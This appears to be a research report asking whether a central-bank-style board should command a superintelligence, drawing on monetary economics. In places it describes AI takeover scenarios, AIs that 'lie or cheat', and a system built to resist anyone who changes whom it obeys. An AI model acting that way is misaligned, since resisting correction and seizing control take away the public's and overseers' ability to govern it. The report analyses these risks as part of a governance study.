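# An independent agency modeled on central banks as commander of a superintelligence

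## What it would mean for an independent board to command a superintelligence

An independent agency is a public body that elected officials cannot instruct and whose heads they cannot dismiss at will. Central banks are the best-known examples. A president of the United States can publicly criticize the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve but cannot order a different one. Economists have long defended this arrangement by arguing that politicians in charge of interest rates would cut them at the wrong times.

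Artificial intelligence may one day pose a similar problem on a much larger scale. If a state came to control an AI system far more capable than any person, somebody would have to decide what the system does. The obvious candidate is the head of government, but another is a board like a central bank's, whose members have long terms and protected jobs. Commanding such a system differs a good deal from setting interest rates, though the case for giving the job to a board looks at first like the case for keeping ministers away from rates.

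### The system and its instructions

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets a higher bar, giving the typical meaning as intelligence that surpasses the sum of human intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, their definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The White House uses the word far more loosely. An executive order of 29 September 2026, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used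 to write "artificial intelligence", a usage that includes even the chatbot on the government's own website.

An obedient superintelligence carries out the instructions of whoever has the authority to give them. It is a large assumption that anyone can build one. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote in September 2026 that today's AIs "appear to occasionally lie or cheat, even when they know better" (quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*). *Keep the Future Human* (2023) raises a different worry, which applies even to obedient systems. A military commander whose adversary has handed decisions to faster machines will have to hand over his own to keep up, and once commanders have handed over enough decisions, humans are in charge only in name.

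Assuming obedience is still useful because it isolates the political problem of who should command the system. If the system ignored instructions, every scheme for choosing a commander would fail. The political problem remains serious even if the system obeys, since it would carry out a foolish or wicked instruction as faithfully as a good one.

Command is the authority to give the system instructions that override all others. Suppose the president tells the system to disable another country's radar, the engineers who run it tell it to wait, and the body with command tells it to ignore them both and work on vaccine research. An obedient system works on vaccine research, even if the army has custody of it, meaning physical and technical possession without the right to decide how anyone uses it.

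### Why the final say could be decisive

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people in every area) will have to write down what the system should do, in a constitution or specification. No such document covers every case, so somebody must fill the gaps and be able to amend it. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board ultimate authority over both. By default, then, the board would control the behaviour of the system and of the later systems the project builds.

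The rest of the argument depends on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If the explosion is large enough, the project moves quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Unless others restrain it in time, it then gains what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. It could still give power back, but only if it chose to.

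The author presents the note as work in progress and the list of feats as speculative. The argument depends on how fast, how sustained and how concentrated the explosion would be, which nobody knows. If progress were slower and competitors were close behind, the board would be more like the head of a very important ministry. The administrative half of the argument would still hold, because whoever settles the gaps and controls the amendments has command, however powerful the system is.

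Forethought also considers who could restrain the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because the state it operates in starts with far more hard power and can intervene. Only other countries could restrain a government-led project, by threatening war or withholding the components for chips. Forethought therefore proposes dividing control among several democratic governments with fixed, weighted votes, under an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. It does not propose insulating anyone from governments. A national board with fourteen-year terms would concentrate control further and for longer, so a reader who accepts Forethought's analysis of the problem has some reason to doubt the central bank model.

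### What makes a central bank independent

A central bank's independence depends on who appoints its heads, how long they serve, on what grounds anyone can dismiss them, whether anyone can give them orders, and where its money comes from.

In the United States, the president appoints the seven members of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve fourteen-year terms, one of which expires every two years. A governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, as the Independent Institute's *Let the Federal Reserve Board Choose Their Own Chair* explains, and so has no reason to seek the president's favor for another term. The Boston Fed's *Why do countries need a central bank?* says this arrangement is meant to prevent a sitting president from picking all the governors. Congress cannot use the annual budget to cut off the Fed's funding because, as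 Lawfare points out, the Fed is funded by interest on the government securities it holds. The president may remove a governor only for cause, which lawyers generally take to mean misconduct or neglect, not a disagreement over policy.

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 does not explicitly forbid the president from instructing the Board. The Board's freedom from instructions rests on the protections just described and on the Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord of 1951, which ended the Fed's wartime practice of holding down the government's borrowing costs.

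West Germany's Bundesbank Act of 1957, by contrast, made the bank expressly independent of instructions from the federal government in exercising its powers. The bank had to support the government's general economic policy, but only as far as its task of safeguarding the currency allowed. Ministers could attend meetings of its Central Bank Council and propose motions, but they had no vote and could delay a decision by no more than two weeks. The federal government nominated only part of the Council, the Directorate, usually for eight years. The upper house of parliament, acting for the states, nominated the other members, who were the presidents of the state central banks.

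The Fed also has a regional element. In *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance*, Conti-Brown traces it to the compromise of 1913, which set up twelve Reserve Banks around the country, and to the reforms of 1935, which left the Fed with two governing committees. These are the Board and a committee that sets interest rates, on which some Reserve Bank presidents vote alongside the governors.

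In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose the objective, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means to an objective that someone else has set. The Fed is the usual example of instrument independence. Congress gave it the aims of stable prices and maximum employment, and it sets the interest rate as it thinks best. But when the law states a goal vaguely, a bank that is free to choose the means also gets some freedom to choose the goal. Congress never defined stable prices with a figure, and the Fed itself adopted the target of 2% inflation. The German statute had no figure either, so the Bundesbank decided for itself how much inflation was compatible with a safe currency.

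### The model board

The "model board" is a hypothetical body, assembled mostly from parts of the Federal Reserve, that gives the argument for independence something definite to apply to. It has seven members with staggered fourteen-year terms, who can be removed only for cause. It also has its own budget and sole command of an obedient superintelligence. The legislature gives the board a mandate, meaning an objective and limits, which the board may not rewrite, so on paper it has only instrument independence.

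The model board is just seven people, an important difference from the Fed and the old Bundesbank, in which regional bodies have a part. Staggered terms also offer less protection than they seem to. With one seat opening every two years, a president who serves eight years fills four of the seven, a majority, even if nobody dies or resigns early.

The model board differs from a central bank most of all in its instruments. A central bank has only a few. It can move an interest rate, lend in an emergency, and write and enforce rules for banks. The model board can use anything the system can do. One can more or less list what a central bank might try in order to keep prices stable, but a list of what the board might try in order to keep the country safe has no obvious end. Instrument independence therefore gives the board far more power than it ever gave a central bank in monetary policy.

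### Commanding a system and regulating the firms that build it

A board that commanded a superintelligence would decide what the system is for, rather than approve or forbid a firm's choice. Regulators and auditors leave that decision to the firm. A regulator tells the firm what it may not do, or what it must do first, and an auditor examines the firm and reports. A regulator can keep a model off the market by refusing to approve it, but the refusal does not set the model to work on a problem such as malaria.

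The Fed sets the interest rate itself and also supervises commercial banks that make their own decisions, which complicates the analogy. People who bring up central banks in connection with AI often mean the supervision. Chris Hughes, in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), would put government examiners inside AI companies, as the Fed and other agencies do in banks. The examiners would also run stress tests in which a company has to show, in scenarios it has not seen before, that its staff can override the system or switch it off. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the Trump administration's AI task force, has pointed to the risk-management models of the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

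The classic argument for central bank independence, however, concerns interest rates, which the bank sets itself. A board commanding a superintelligence would likewise act directly rather than supervise others. Support for a supervisory "Fed for AI" is therefore not evidence of support for independent command.

### The nearest proposals

The phrase "Federal Reserve for AI" goes back at least to June 2023, when Marketplace's *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023) asked whether a central bank's structure might suit AI regulation. The appeal was that central banks around the world share expertise, so they understand a financial crisis in similar terms and act accordingly. Protection from politicians was not part of the appeal. The idea was a starting point for regulation and did not specify a board or its powers.

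In April 2026, a draft addressed to congressional stakeholders, *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026), proposed a much closer match in form: a Federal AI Safety Commission of seven Senate-confirmed members. They would serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No party could hold more than four seats. The members would elect their own chair, which Lumiere presents as going beyond the Fed's independence. Fees from AI developers would fund the commission so that Congress could not squeeze its budget. Lumiere claims that no single president could fill a majority of the seats, but this is wrong for the arithmetical reason already given.

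The commission would have almost every feature of the model board except command. It would review and certify the most advanced models before their public release, watch for new capabilities and risks, coordinate with its counterparts abroad and publish safety assessments. It could block a system's public release, but the system's owner and users would decide what it did after certification.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, sketches a body with more ways to intervene and weaker protection. He favours about five members and a chair. The commission would report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation. It could investigate, demand disclosures from AI companies, make rules and impose civil penalties. It could also issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. He leaves open whether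 it should license models. Emergency orders come closest to command, since they would let officials tell a company to act at once, but they are meant for stopping disasters, and the commission would have to act through the company. Sunstein sees a good argument for making the commission independent but doubts that Congress still can, after Supreme Court rulings that left the Fed as the main exception. Failing that, he suggests, the president might publicly promise to respect the members' tenure, though nobody could enforce that promise.

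Other plans also fall short of command. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator that the White House controls. *Independent AGI Safety Companies* would give safety bodies an independence charter "similar to central banks", and would have them build shutdown mechanisms and approve systems before deployment. The Sanders–Casar bill would grant the most power. Its Department of Artificial Intelligence could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or render them inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. But this would be a cabinet department rather than an independent agency, and under a permanent ban on superintelligence there would be no such system for it to command.

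Some proposals put a public body in charge of the system itself. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would create a facility with a global monopoly on developing advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggests that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* aims, among other things, to prevent any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) deals with a project under the US government, and cites a RAND report that found it may be impossible, without government help, to keep well-resourced states from stealing a model. These plans rely for protection on secrecy, monopoly or the participation of several governments, and none relies on officials whom governments cannot dismiss.

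The bodies described so far would either be insulated from political pressure or command a superintelligence, but not both. Searches of the web, the research literature and the news found no proposal to combine the two. This is only weak evidence that no such proposal exists, but it means this report must build the case for the model board from its parts, without an advocate's version to follow.

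American practice in late 2026 is a long way from any of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported on 3 December that six companies have signed a voluntary accord that requires them to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Clayton's task force reports to the president. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, judges that Congress and the president are far from agreeing on what the government's role should be.

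### The argument in five premises

The case for the model board, put as strongly as the analogy with central banks allows, runs as follows.

1. Elected governments that held command of a superintelligence would be tempted to misuse or mismanage it.
2. Insulating a board from elected governments removes the temptation.
3. The law can state the board's task as a mandate.
4. The board stays answerable for how it carries out the mandate.
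5. The insulation holds under pressure.

Therefore command should go to the model board.

The opening premise covers two different fears, mismanagement and misuse. The Boston Fed gives the standard monetary example of mismanagement, in which a politician may want lower interest rates just before an election and the inflation arrives later. The politician need not intend any harm. Misuse would include a government turning the system on its opponents so that it never faced another election, and monetary policy offers no real parallel to that. In a September 2026 post that Truthout reproduces, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Anyone who agrees with him rejects the premise, at least while a president they consider strong and smart is in office.

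The second premise is true only if read narrowly. Long terms remove the temptation that comes from having to win elections, but they do nothing about the other motives of seven people who command the most powerful system in existence. The argument depends on the stronger claim that the insulated board would be less tempted overall.

Congress could state the Fed's aims in a few words because most people roughly agree on what stable prices are and a statistical office can measure them. It is far from obvious that there are aims for a system that can do nearly everything that people could similarly agree on and measure.

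Critics dispute the fourth premise even for central banks. Katz and Miran (2024), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, complain that Fed officials can face pressure to resign over improper personal trading but not over ruinous policy errors. They want shorter terms and more presidential oversight. If they are right about a body that only steers interest rates and supervises banks, a board commanding a superintelligence starts from a worse position, because its errors could be larger and harder to reverse.

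The fifth premise is in tension with the fourth, since each protection that keeps a president from interfering also makes the board harder to hold to account. A legislature that loses patience with its central bank can change the statute, and the bank cannot resist. A government might end the model board's insulation the same way, for instance during a war. But if Forethought is right about the power that command could confer, the board might also be able to refuse, and its independence would then no longer depend on the law that granted it.

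## Credible commitment: why a government might bind itself

Whether a board's independence would survive a war matters only if some government grants that independence. A government in control of a superintelligence would have little obvious reason to hand command to seven people it could not dismiss. Central banks pose the same puzzle on a smaller scale. Economists answer that a government can do better by giving up a freedom, because other people act on how they expect it to use that freedom.

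### Time inconsistency

The idea comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a policy consistent if the policymaker always picks whatever is best given what has already happened. They show that such a policy can leave society worse off, even when everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows exactly what each action will do. People decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do tomorrow. By tomorrow those decisions have already been made, so a government that simply does what is best from then on has no reason to consider how it influenced them.

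One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it is best that nobody builds houses there, but once houses are built, it is best to protect them with costly dams and levees. The government announces that it will not build any. Nobody believes this, because the government will clearly give in once there are enough houses. So people build, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let anyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have had much less reason to invent.

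Economists call a promise time inconsistent if making it is best beforehand but keeping it is no longer best afterwards. Even a far-sighted, well-meaning policymaker can face this problem. The policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper weighs the effects of each decision on the entire future. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) notes that it is easy to see why people complain about government when the ruler is a greedy despot or when members of society want different things. Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because the problem arose even among identical households.

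The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize applies the idea of time inconsistency to taxes as well as monetary policy. González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, still treats time inconsistency as the basic economic reason for making central banks independent.

### The inflation case in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give a version of the inflation problem that one can work by hand. With the cost of inflation scaled to keep the numbers simple, the government minimises the loss

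½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they made their plans, and b is the benefit of each point of surprise. The first term is the cost of inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the gain from catching people out. Unexpected inflation can lower unemployment, and it shrinks the real value of what the government owes. The US public debt stood at around $1 trillion in 1981, so Barro and Gordon put the value of a one-point surprise at about $10 billion. The Federal Reserve's revenue from creating money that year was only about $8 billion.

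Suppose b is 4 and people believe a promise of zero inflation. The loss is then ½π² − 4π, which is lowest at π = 4, where it equals 8 − 16 = −8. Breaking the promise is therefore better than keeping it, which would give a loss of 0. But the public can do the same calculation, so people expect inflation of 4. The government delivers 4, nobody is surprised, and the loss is 8, with no gain to offset it.

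The government cannot avoid this loss by choosing zero anyway. If people expect 4 and get 0, the surprise adds to the loss, which rises to 16, twice what it is when they get the 4 they expect. To cut the loss from 8 to 0, the government needs a promise that people believe, and they will believe it only if they can see that the government will not or cannot break it.

Concern for its reputation might lead a government to keep its promises even without a law. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise people expect the high inflation rate for one period and then trust the government again. If the government breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains 8 now and loses 8 a period later. It gives the later loss less weight, so it breaks the promise. It can, however, keep a less ambitious one. If it values the next period at 90% of the present one, the lowest inflation it can credibly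 promise is about 0.2; if it values it at only half, the lowest is about 1.3. In a war, surprise inflation becomes more valuable to the government and the future matters less to it, so the lowest rate it can credibly promise rises.

Reputation also may not restrain a government if everyone knows which period is the last. Nobody can punish the government for cheating in that period, so people expect it to cheat then whatever it does before. This removes the punishment for cheating one period earlier, and so on back to the start. Barro and Gordon add that this need not happen when people are unsure what the policymaker wants.

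Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a remedy in which the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. A banker who dislikes it four times as much minimises 2π² − 4(π − πᵉ) and chooses inflation of 1. People expect this, so society's loss falls from 8 to ½. Society therefore gains by appointing someone whose values differ from its own. Economists have since looked for this effect in inflation statistics.

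But a conservative banker responds poorly to shocks. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff gives the example of a country that needs to inflate away part of its debt to prepare for a war. If the emergency raises b by 8, the best rule society could write would let inflation rise by 8 points, while the conservative banker would allow 2. In Rogoff's 1985 model, this poor response makes employment swing more, so his ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

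A numerical target may avoid this drawback. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, the government gives an ordinary banker an inflation target that is lower than the rate it wants by exactly the amount of the bias. In the example, the target is −4, which produces inflation of 0 and leaves the banker free to respond fully to the war. The result holds only if unemployment does not persist from one period to the next and the government can name and measure the quantity it targets.

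### Promises about a superintelligence

The same reasoning applies to command only if the government needs something from others now, and whether they provide it depends on how they expect the commander to act later. Before the system exists, the government may need investors' money, the opposition's votes for the budget, and restraint from countries that could attack its data centres or withhold chips. If Forethought is right that the system could confer a decisive strategic advantage, the government will need far less from them afterwards. It would therefore have to bind itself early, while others still have something to offer in return.

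Reputation is a poor substitute for a binding commitment in this case. In Barro and Gordon's model, a policymaker who cheats has to face the same public in the next period. A government that used a superintelligence to make itself unassailable would no longer have to fear the public's response, and people dealing with it beforehand could foresee this.

One way to sort the promises a government might want to make about the system is to ask whether it would break them even if it wanted exactly what its citizens want. If so, the problem is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott identified. If not, the worry is a conflict of interest or how much power the system gives whoever commands it.

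A government that shared its citizens' aims would not want to silence its opponents, so it would keep a promise never to use the system against them even if nothing forced it to. People fear that they will get a different sort of government, or that this one will change once it has the means, which is a fear of concentrated power. The party in office still has a reason to bind itself, since it may lose the next election and find the system in its opponents' hands. But it needs a rule that stops anybody from using the system this way, including the board, whose seven insulated members could turn it on both parties. The members probably have less to gain from crushing a party than a rival party has, which counts in favour of the model board but gives no protection if they come to want power for themselves.

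A promise to share the benefits could take several forms. In one, pension funds pay for data centres in return for part of what the system earns. Once the data centres are built, a government devoted to its citizens could seize those earnings to spend on hospitals without losing the data centres. Barro and Gordon describe surprise inflation as this kind of levy on capital that people have already accumulated. Investors foresee the levy, so they don't invest. This is time inconsistency in the full sense, and a board could solve it if it had a duty to pay the investors and no responsibility for funding hospitals.

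A promise to give every citizen a share is different, because a government on the citizens' side would keep it, while one that preferred to enrich its friends would break it out of self-interest. A board helps only if its members' interests are closer to the public's than the government's are.

Other countries might give up their own projects in return for a share of the benefits from the leading country's superintelligence. Once they have dismantled those projects, the leading country's citizens would gain by keeping everything, and their government may agree with them. For the leading country, this is another case of time inconsistency, but it is also a conflict of interest between countries. A board would keep such a promise only if the law required it to, or if its members cared more about foreigners than the voters do. Such members would resemble Rogoff's conservative central banker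 and have the same drawback of responding too little to shocks at home, so they might keep shipping medicine abroad during a domestic epidemic.

A promise to respect other states is even harder to make credible. A neighbour deciding whether to sabotage the project would worry that the leading country will later disarm it, mainly because the two countries' interests differ. Insulating the agency from elections would do little about this, because its seven members, all Americans nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, may see those interests much as the president does. Insulation would help against a president who wanted a quick victory abroad before an election, but that is a small part of the neighbour's worry. It could even make matters worse if voters dislike foreign interventions more than the members do.

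The agreed pace of development is the closest parallel to the flood plain example, at least within one country. Suppose the government says it will let the system design its successors only at a set rate. Companies expect it to relent, so they borrow and build. When the debts fall due, holding to the pace would cause bankruptcies and job losses, and a government that cared only about the public's welfare would relent. If the companies had known that a board would hold to the pace despite the bankruptcies, they would not have built so much.

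Impatience makes the commitment problem worse, as it does with a rate cut before an election. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, bases his case for independence on the delay between the benefits of such a cut and its costs. He estimates that output and jobs rise after two or three months, and inflation after a year or two. Faster AI development could follow the same pattern, with profits and new medicines arriving before any disaster. Fourteen-year terms are a sensible remedy for this impatience.

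An agreement between rival countries on pace poses a different problem. Each country would like the other to slow down while it presses ahead, and would like this as much before signing as after. A board with a mandate to serve the national interest would have the same incentive to cheat, while one ordered to keep the agreement could hold its country back as the rival raced ahead in secret.

### Whether delegation only moves the problem

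If the government appoints the right people and promises to leave them alone, that promise may be no more credible than the one it replaces. Bennett McCallum raised this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). If nothing can bind a government absolutely, nothing can bind the government and its central bank taken together, and a contract between them only relocates the motive to cheat. In the example, once the banker has convinced everyone to expect zero inflation and people have made their plans, the government can gain 8 by overruling the banker. People who foresee this will expect inflation of 4 from the beginning.

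McCallum thinks a central bank can avoid high inflation even when no rule stops it from exploiting people's expectations, because it can see where that leads and choose not to do it. An elected government with a superintelligence could presumably keep its word in the same way, but other countries would still have to decide in advance whether to count on that.

Rogoff argues that a central bank is more than "a mere veil" for the government because taking the power back is slow. Congress holds hearings and debates, and somebody usually has a reason to stall because surprise inflation helps debtors but hurts creditors. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) similarly argue that political institutions can delay a change to the bank's contract, reduce what the government gains from it or prevent it. They cite the European Central Bank as a case of credible delegation. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation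 of Monetary Policy*, find that delegation lets more economies sustain zero inflation if sacking the central banker is costly.

Against them, *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* offers a proof that such costs solve the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the contract. The numbers suggest how costs can help without being a full solution. If overruling the banker costs the government 10 in delay and embarrassment, a gain of 8 is not worth it and the banker is safe. But if a war raises b to 12, the gain is 72 and a cost of 10 protects nobody. (In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model this is deliberate, because society sets the cost so that the government overrides the bank only in extreme conditions.)

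The reply works well enough for central banks because the temptation is usually modest and a monetary surprise wears off. Rogoff relies on the second point, arguing that if surprises have only short-term effects, even a short commitment is worth having, because people can adjust their expectations before it runs out. With a superintelligence, the temptation could be permanent control of the state, which would outweigh any embarrassment. A government that got command for even a week might do things that no later vote could undo. Delay would still help against temptations that pass, such as panic in the first days of a crisis. It would also give other countries some warning, though they might be able to do little with it.

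The government might be able to take command back quickly and out of public view. If the army has custody of the machines, the president could order the soldiers guarding them to let in different operators, without a vote in Congress. Whether the system still obeyed the board would depend on how its engineers had defined the people it must obey.

That choice of definition raises McCallum's problem in another form. If engineers build the system to obey whoever the law currently names, the government can take back command by changing the law. They could instead build it to obey only the board and the successors the board approves, and to resist anyone who tries to change this. McCallum's objection assumes that no absolute commitment device exists, which is a safe assumption about monetary policy, but a superintelligence of the second kind might be such a device. The government's promise would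 then be perfectly credible, and no voter, court or legislature could correct the board. Rogoff's reason for not choosing a banker who cares only about inflation is much stronger here, since nobody can foresee every emergency in which the country would need to change course.

### Whether anyone could check who holds command

A promise does the government no good unless others believe it. In the inflation example, a government that holds inflation at zero while people expect 4 suffers a loss of 16, compared with 8 if it had never tried. Similarly, if a state gave up command but its rivals didn't believe it had, they would race against the state or sabotage it anyway, and its elected leaders would have lost the power to respond.

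People can check on a central bank fairly well. It announces an interest rate, banks lend to one another at close to that rate, and a statistical office publishes the inflation figures. One reason Rogoff gives for simple rules is that the public has to be able to tell when the bank has broken one. But inflation depends partly on events the bank does not control. Barro and Gordon suggest that people who cannot distinguish the effects of those events from the bank's own choices would stop trusting the bank whenever inflation passed some threshold, and would sometimes blame it for bad luck.

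It would be much harder to check who commands a superintelligence. An outsider would have to know that the board's instructions prevail over everyone else's and that no second copy of the system takes orders from somebody else. A public test in which the system carried out an instruction the president opposed would prove little, because a president with a secret way to overrule the board would save it for something more important. Cryptographic signatures could confirm that the members had approved an instruction, but couldn't rule out that someone else was sending unsigned ones. Technical inspection also wouldn't reveal whether the seven members were consulting the president privately before every vote.

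It would also be hard to know what the agency's members wanted. Rogoff thinks the public can learn something about a prospective central banker from his career, his past statements and whether his friends are bankers. No candidate for this agency would have commanded a superintelligence before, and even a judge with forty blameless years on the bench would not have faced a temptation of that size.

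Citizens are better placed than foreigners to find out whether the board is a sham. Their courts, journalists, legislators with security clearances, and engineers who may be willing to talk might together expose one after a few years. A foreign government would want its own inspectors near the hardware and the logs, but the host would fear that they would steal the system. The secrecy that protects the system from theft would also hide a second copy. A foreign government that cannot inspect has little reason to care how long the board's members serve. It would do better to demand a share of control, so that certain instructions could not take effect without its consent.

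## What the record of central bank independence shows

If Barro and Gordon's argument is right, inflation should be lower where politicians cannot control interest rates. Most studies of the question find that it is, but their results differ on how large the difference is, in which countries it appears and whether independence causes it. Each of these disagreements affects how far the record supports the model board.

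### Turning a statute into a number

Researchers usually measure independence by scoring central bank laws. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) describes the two scoring systems that most later work builds on. The system of Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini (1991) has a political part, which covers the appointment of the board, the government's role in monetary policy and the bank's formal responsibilities, and an economic part, which covers whether the bank has to finance government debt. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored 16 characteristics for 72 countries. They gave half the weight to limits on lending to the government and only a fifth to the rules for appointing and dismissing the governor.

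Those weights matter because the model board's main protections are long terms and removal only for cause. A study that uses the 1992 index and finds that independence lowers inflation may mostly be measuring the effect of limits on lending to the treasury. Those limits restrict what the bank may do but do not protect the people who run it. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, cite a 1997 finding by De Haan and Kooi that freedom to choose monetary tools explains inflation better than the bankers' personal autonomy does. If that is right, tenure is one of the less important parts of central bank independence.

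Two teams can also read the same statute differently. In 1998 Mangano compared the two indices on the nine criteria they share, in 17 countries. Acemoglu and colleagues quote his finding that Italy was the only country where the teams had scored every criterion alike. In nearly 60% of the countries, they disagreed on the seemingly yes-or-no question of whether the central bank could legally buy new debt straight from the government. Later indices have not ended the disagreement, and Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (2026), still find striking differences between the scores that legal indices give to some central banks.

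Much of the newest work uses an index from Davide Romelli. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli 2025) presents the latest version, which covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and uses 42 criteria to score independence from 0 to 1. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli 2025) reports an average score of about 0.49 in the 1970s and 0.69 in 2018–2023. It also counts 348 reforms that increased independence between 1972 and 2023 and 95 that reduced it, so legislatures do take independence back. Increases continued to outnumber declines after 2016, by 35 to 7 in a count by Romelli cited by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. IMFS also cites a warning from the political scientist Ana Carolina Garriga that the global trend hides many reversals in particular regions.

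Another way to measure independence is to count how often governors lose their jobs, whatever the statute says. If every new president brings in a new governor, a legal guarantee of tenure means little. But a governor who lasts twenty years by doing whatever the president wants looks independent on this measure. Governments can also weaken the bank without replacing its governor. *Populism and central bank independence* (Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan) reports that populists have done this by changing the law. The measure also counts departures that do no harm. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) examines 132 changes of governor in 28 economies and finds that people's long-term expectations of inflation rose only when the government had political motives for the appointment and the new governor held unorthodox views.

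### What the comparisons found

The best-known result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared average inflation from 1955 to 1988 in 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. The paper found little sign that independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, or made growth and unemployment more volatile. This was good news for independence, because in Rogoff's model a conservative central banker lowers inflation but causes larger swings in employment.

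Sixteen countries is a small sample, and most of them had fixed exchange rates until 1971, which left any central bank less to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists mixing periods of fixed and floating rates as one of the weaknesses of this literature.

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, used a larger sample of 62 countries over 1973–94 to test whether the pattern held after controlling for other differences. Among the 18 high-income countries, full legal independence was associated with annual inflation about 7 percentage points lower than no independence in a simple comparison. When they controlled for eight other characteristics, such as openness to trade, government debt and political instability, the estimate fell to about 3.5 points and could easily be due to chance. In the poorer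 countries, independence was associated with higher inflation. They concluded that institutional arrangements play almost no role once other factors are held constant. Openness had a much clearer effect. Across the sample, a country whose import share was one standard deviation lower had inflation almost 8 points higher.

That conclusion is too strong for the rich countries. Nine explanatory variables are a lot for 18 observations, so a real effect of moderate size could easily go undetected. One of the nine is each country's inflation from 1948 to 1972. The Bundesbank was already independent for most of those years, so if its independence kept prices stable, the regression would attribute some of that effect to Germany's past inflation.

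*Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) combined 59 studies and found significant publication bias, meaning that results showing an effect were more likely to be published, but also an effect that remained after allowing for that bias. An earlier working-paper version reports that the relationship in OECD countries depended on the choice of index and period. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Iwasaki and Uegaki, 2015) pooled 282 estimates and found that independence went with lower inflation both in formerly communist countries and elsewhere. Pooling addresses chance and selective publication, but it cannot show that independence caused the lower inflation if the original studies mistook correlation for causation.

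Newer studies compare each country with itself before and after a reform. Athanasopoulos and colleagues do this for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They estimate that moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top quarter eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 points in developing ones. The effect builds slowly because, they argue, people need time to learn whether a reform is real. Jung and colleagues study the same countries and years but measure how much faster the money supply grows than the economy. They find that larger reforms take ten years to have their full effect, and that reforms have more effect in countries that have not reversed earlier ones.

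Some recent work still finds no benefit from independence. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies during the calm decades before the financial crisis, which found that the overall quality of a country's institutions was consistently linked to its central bank's performance, while independence had no significant effect. The inflation surge of 2022 depended mainly on how much a country imported from Russia, probably gas. Even so, Eijffinger and de Haan judge that most of the recent studies of changes in legal independence link it to lower inflation.

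### Whether independence is the cause

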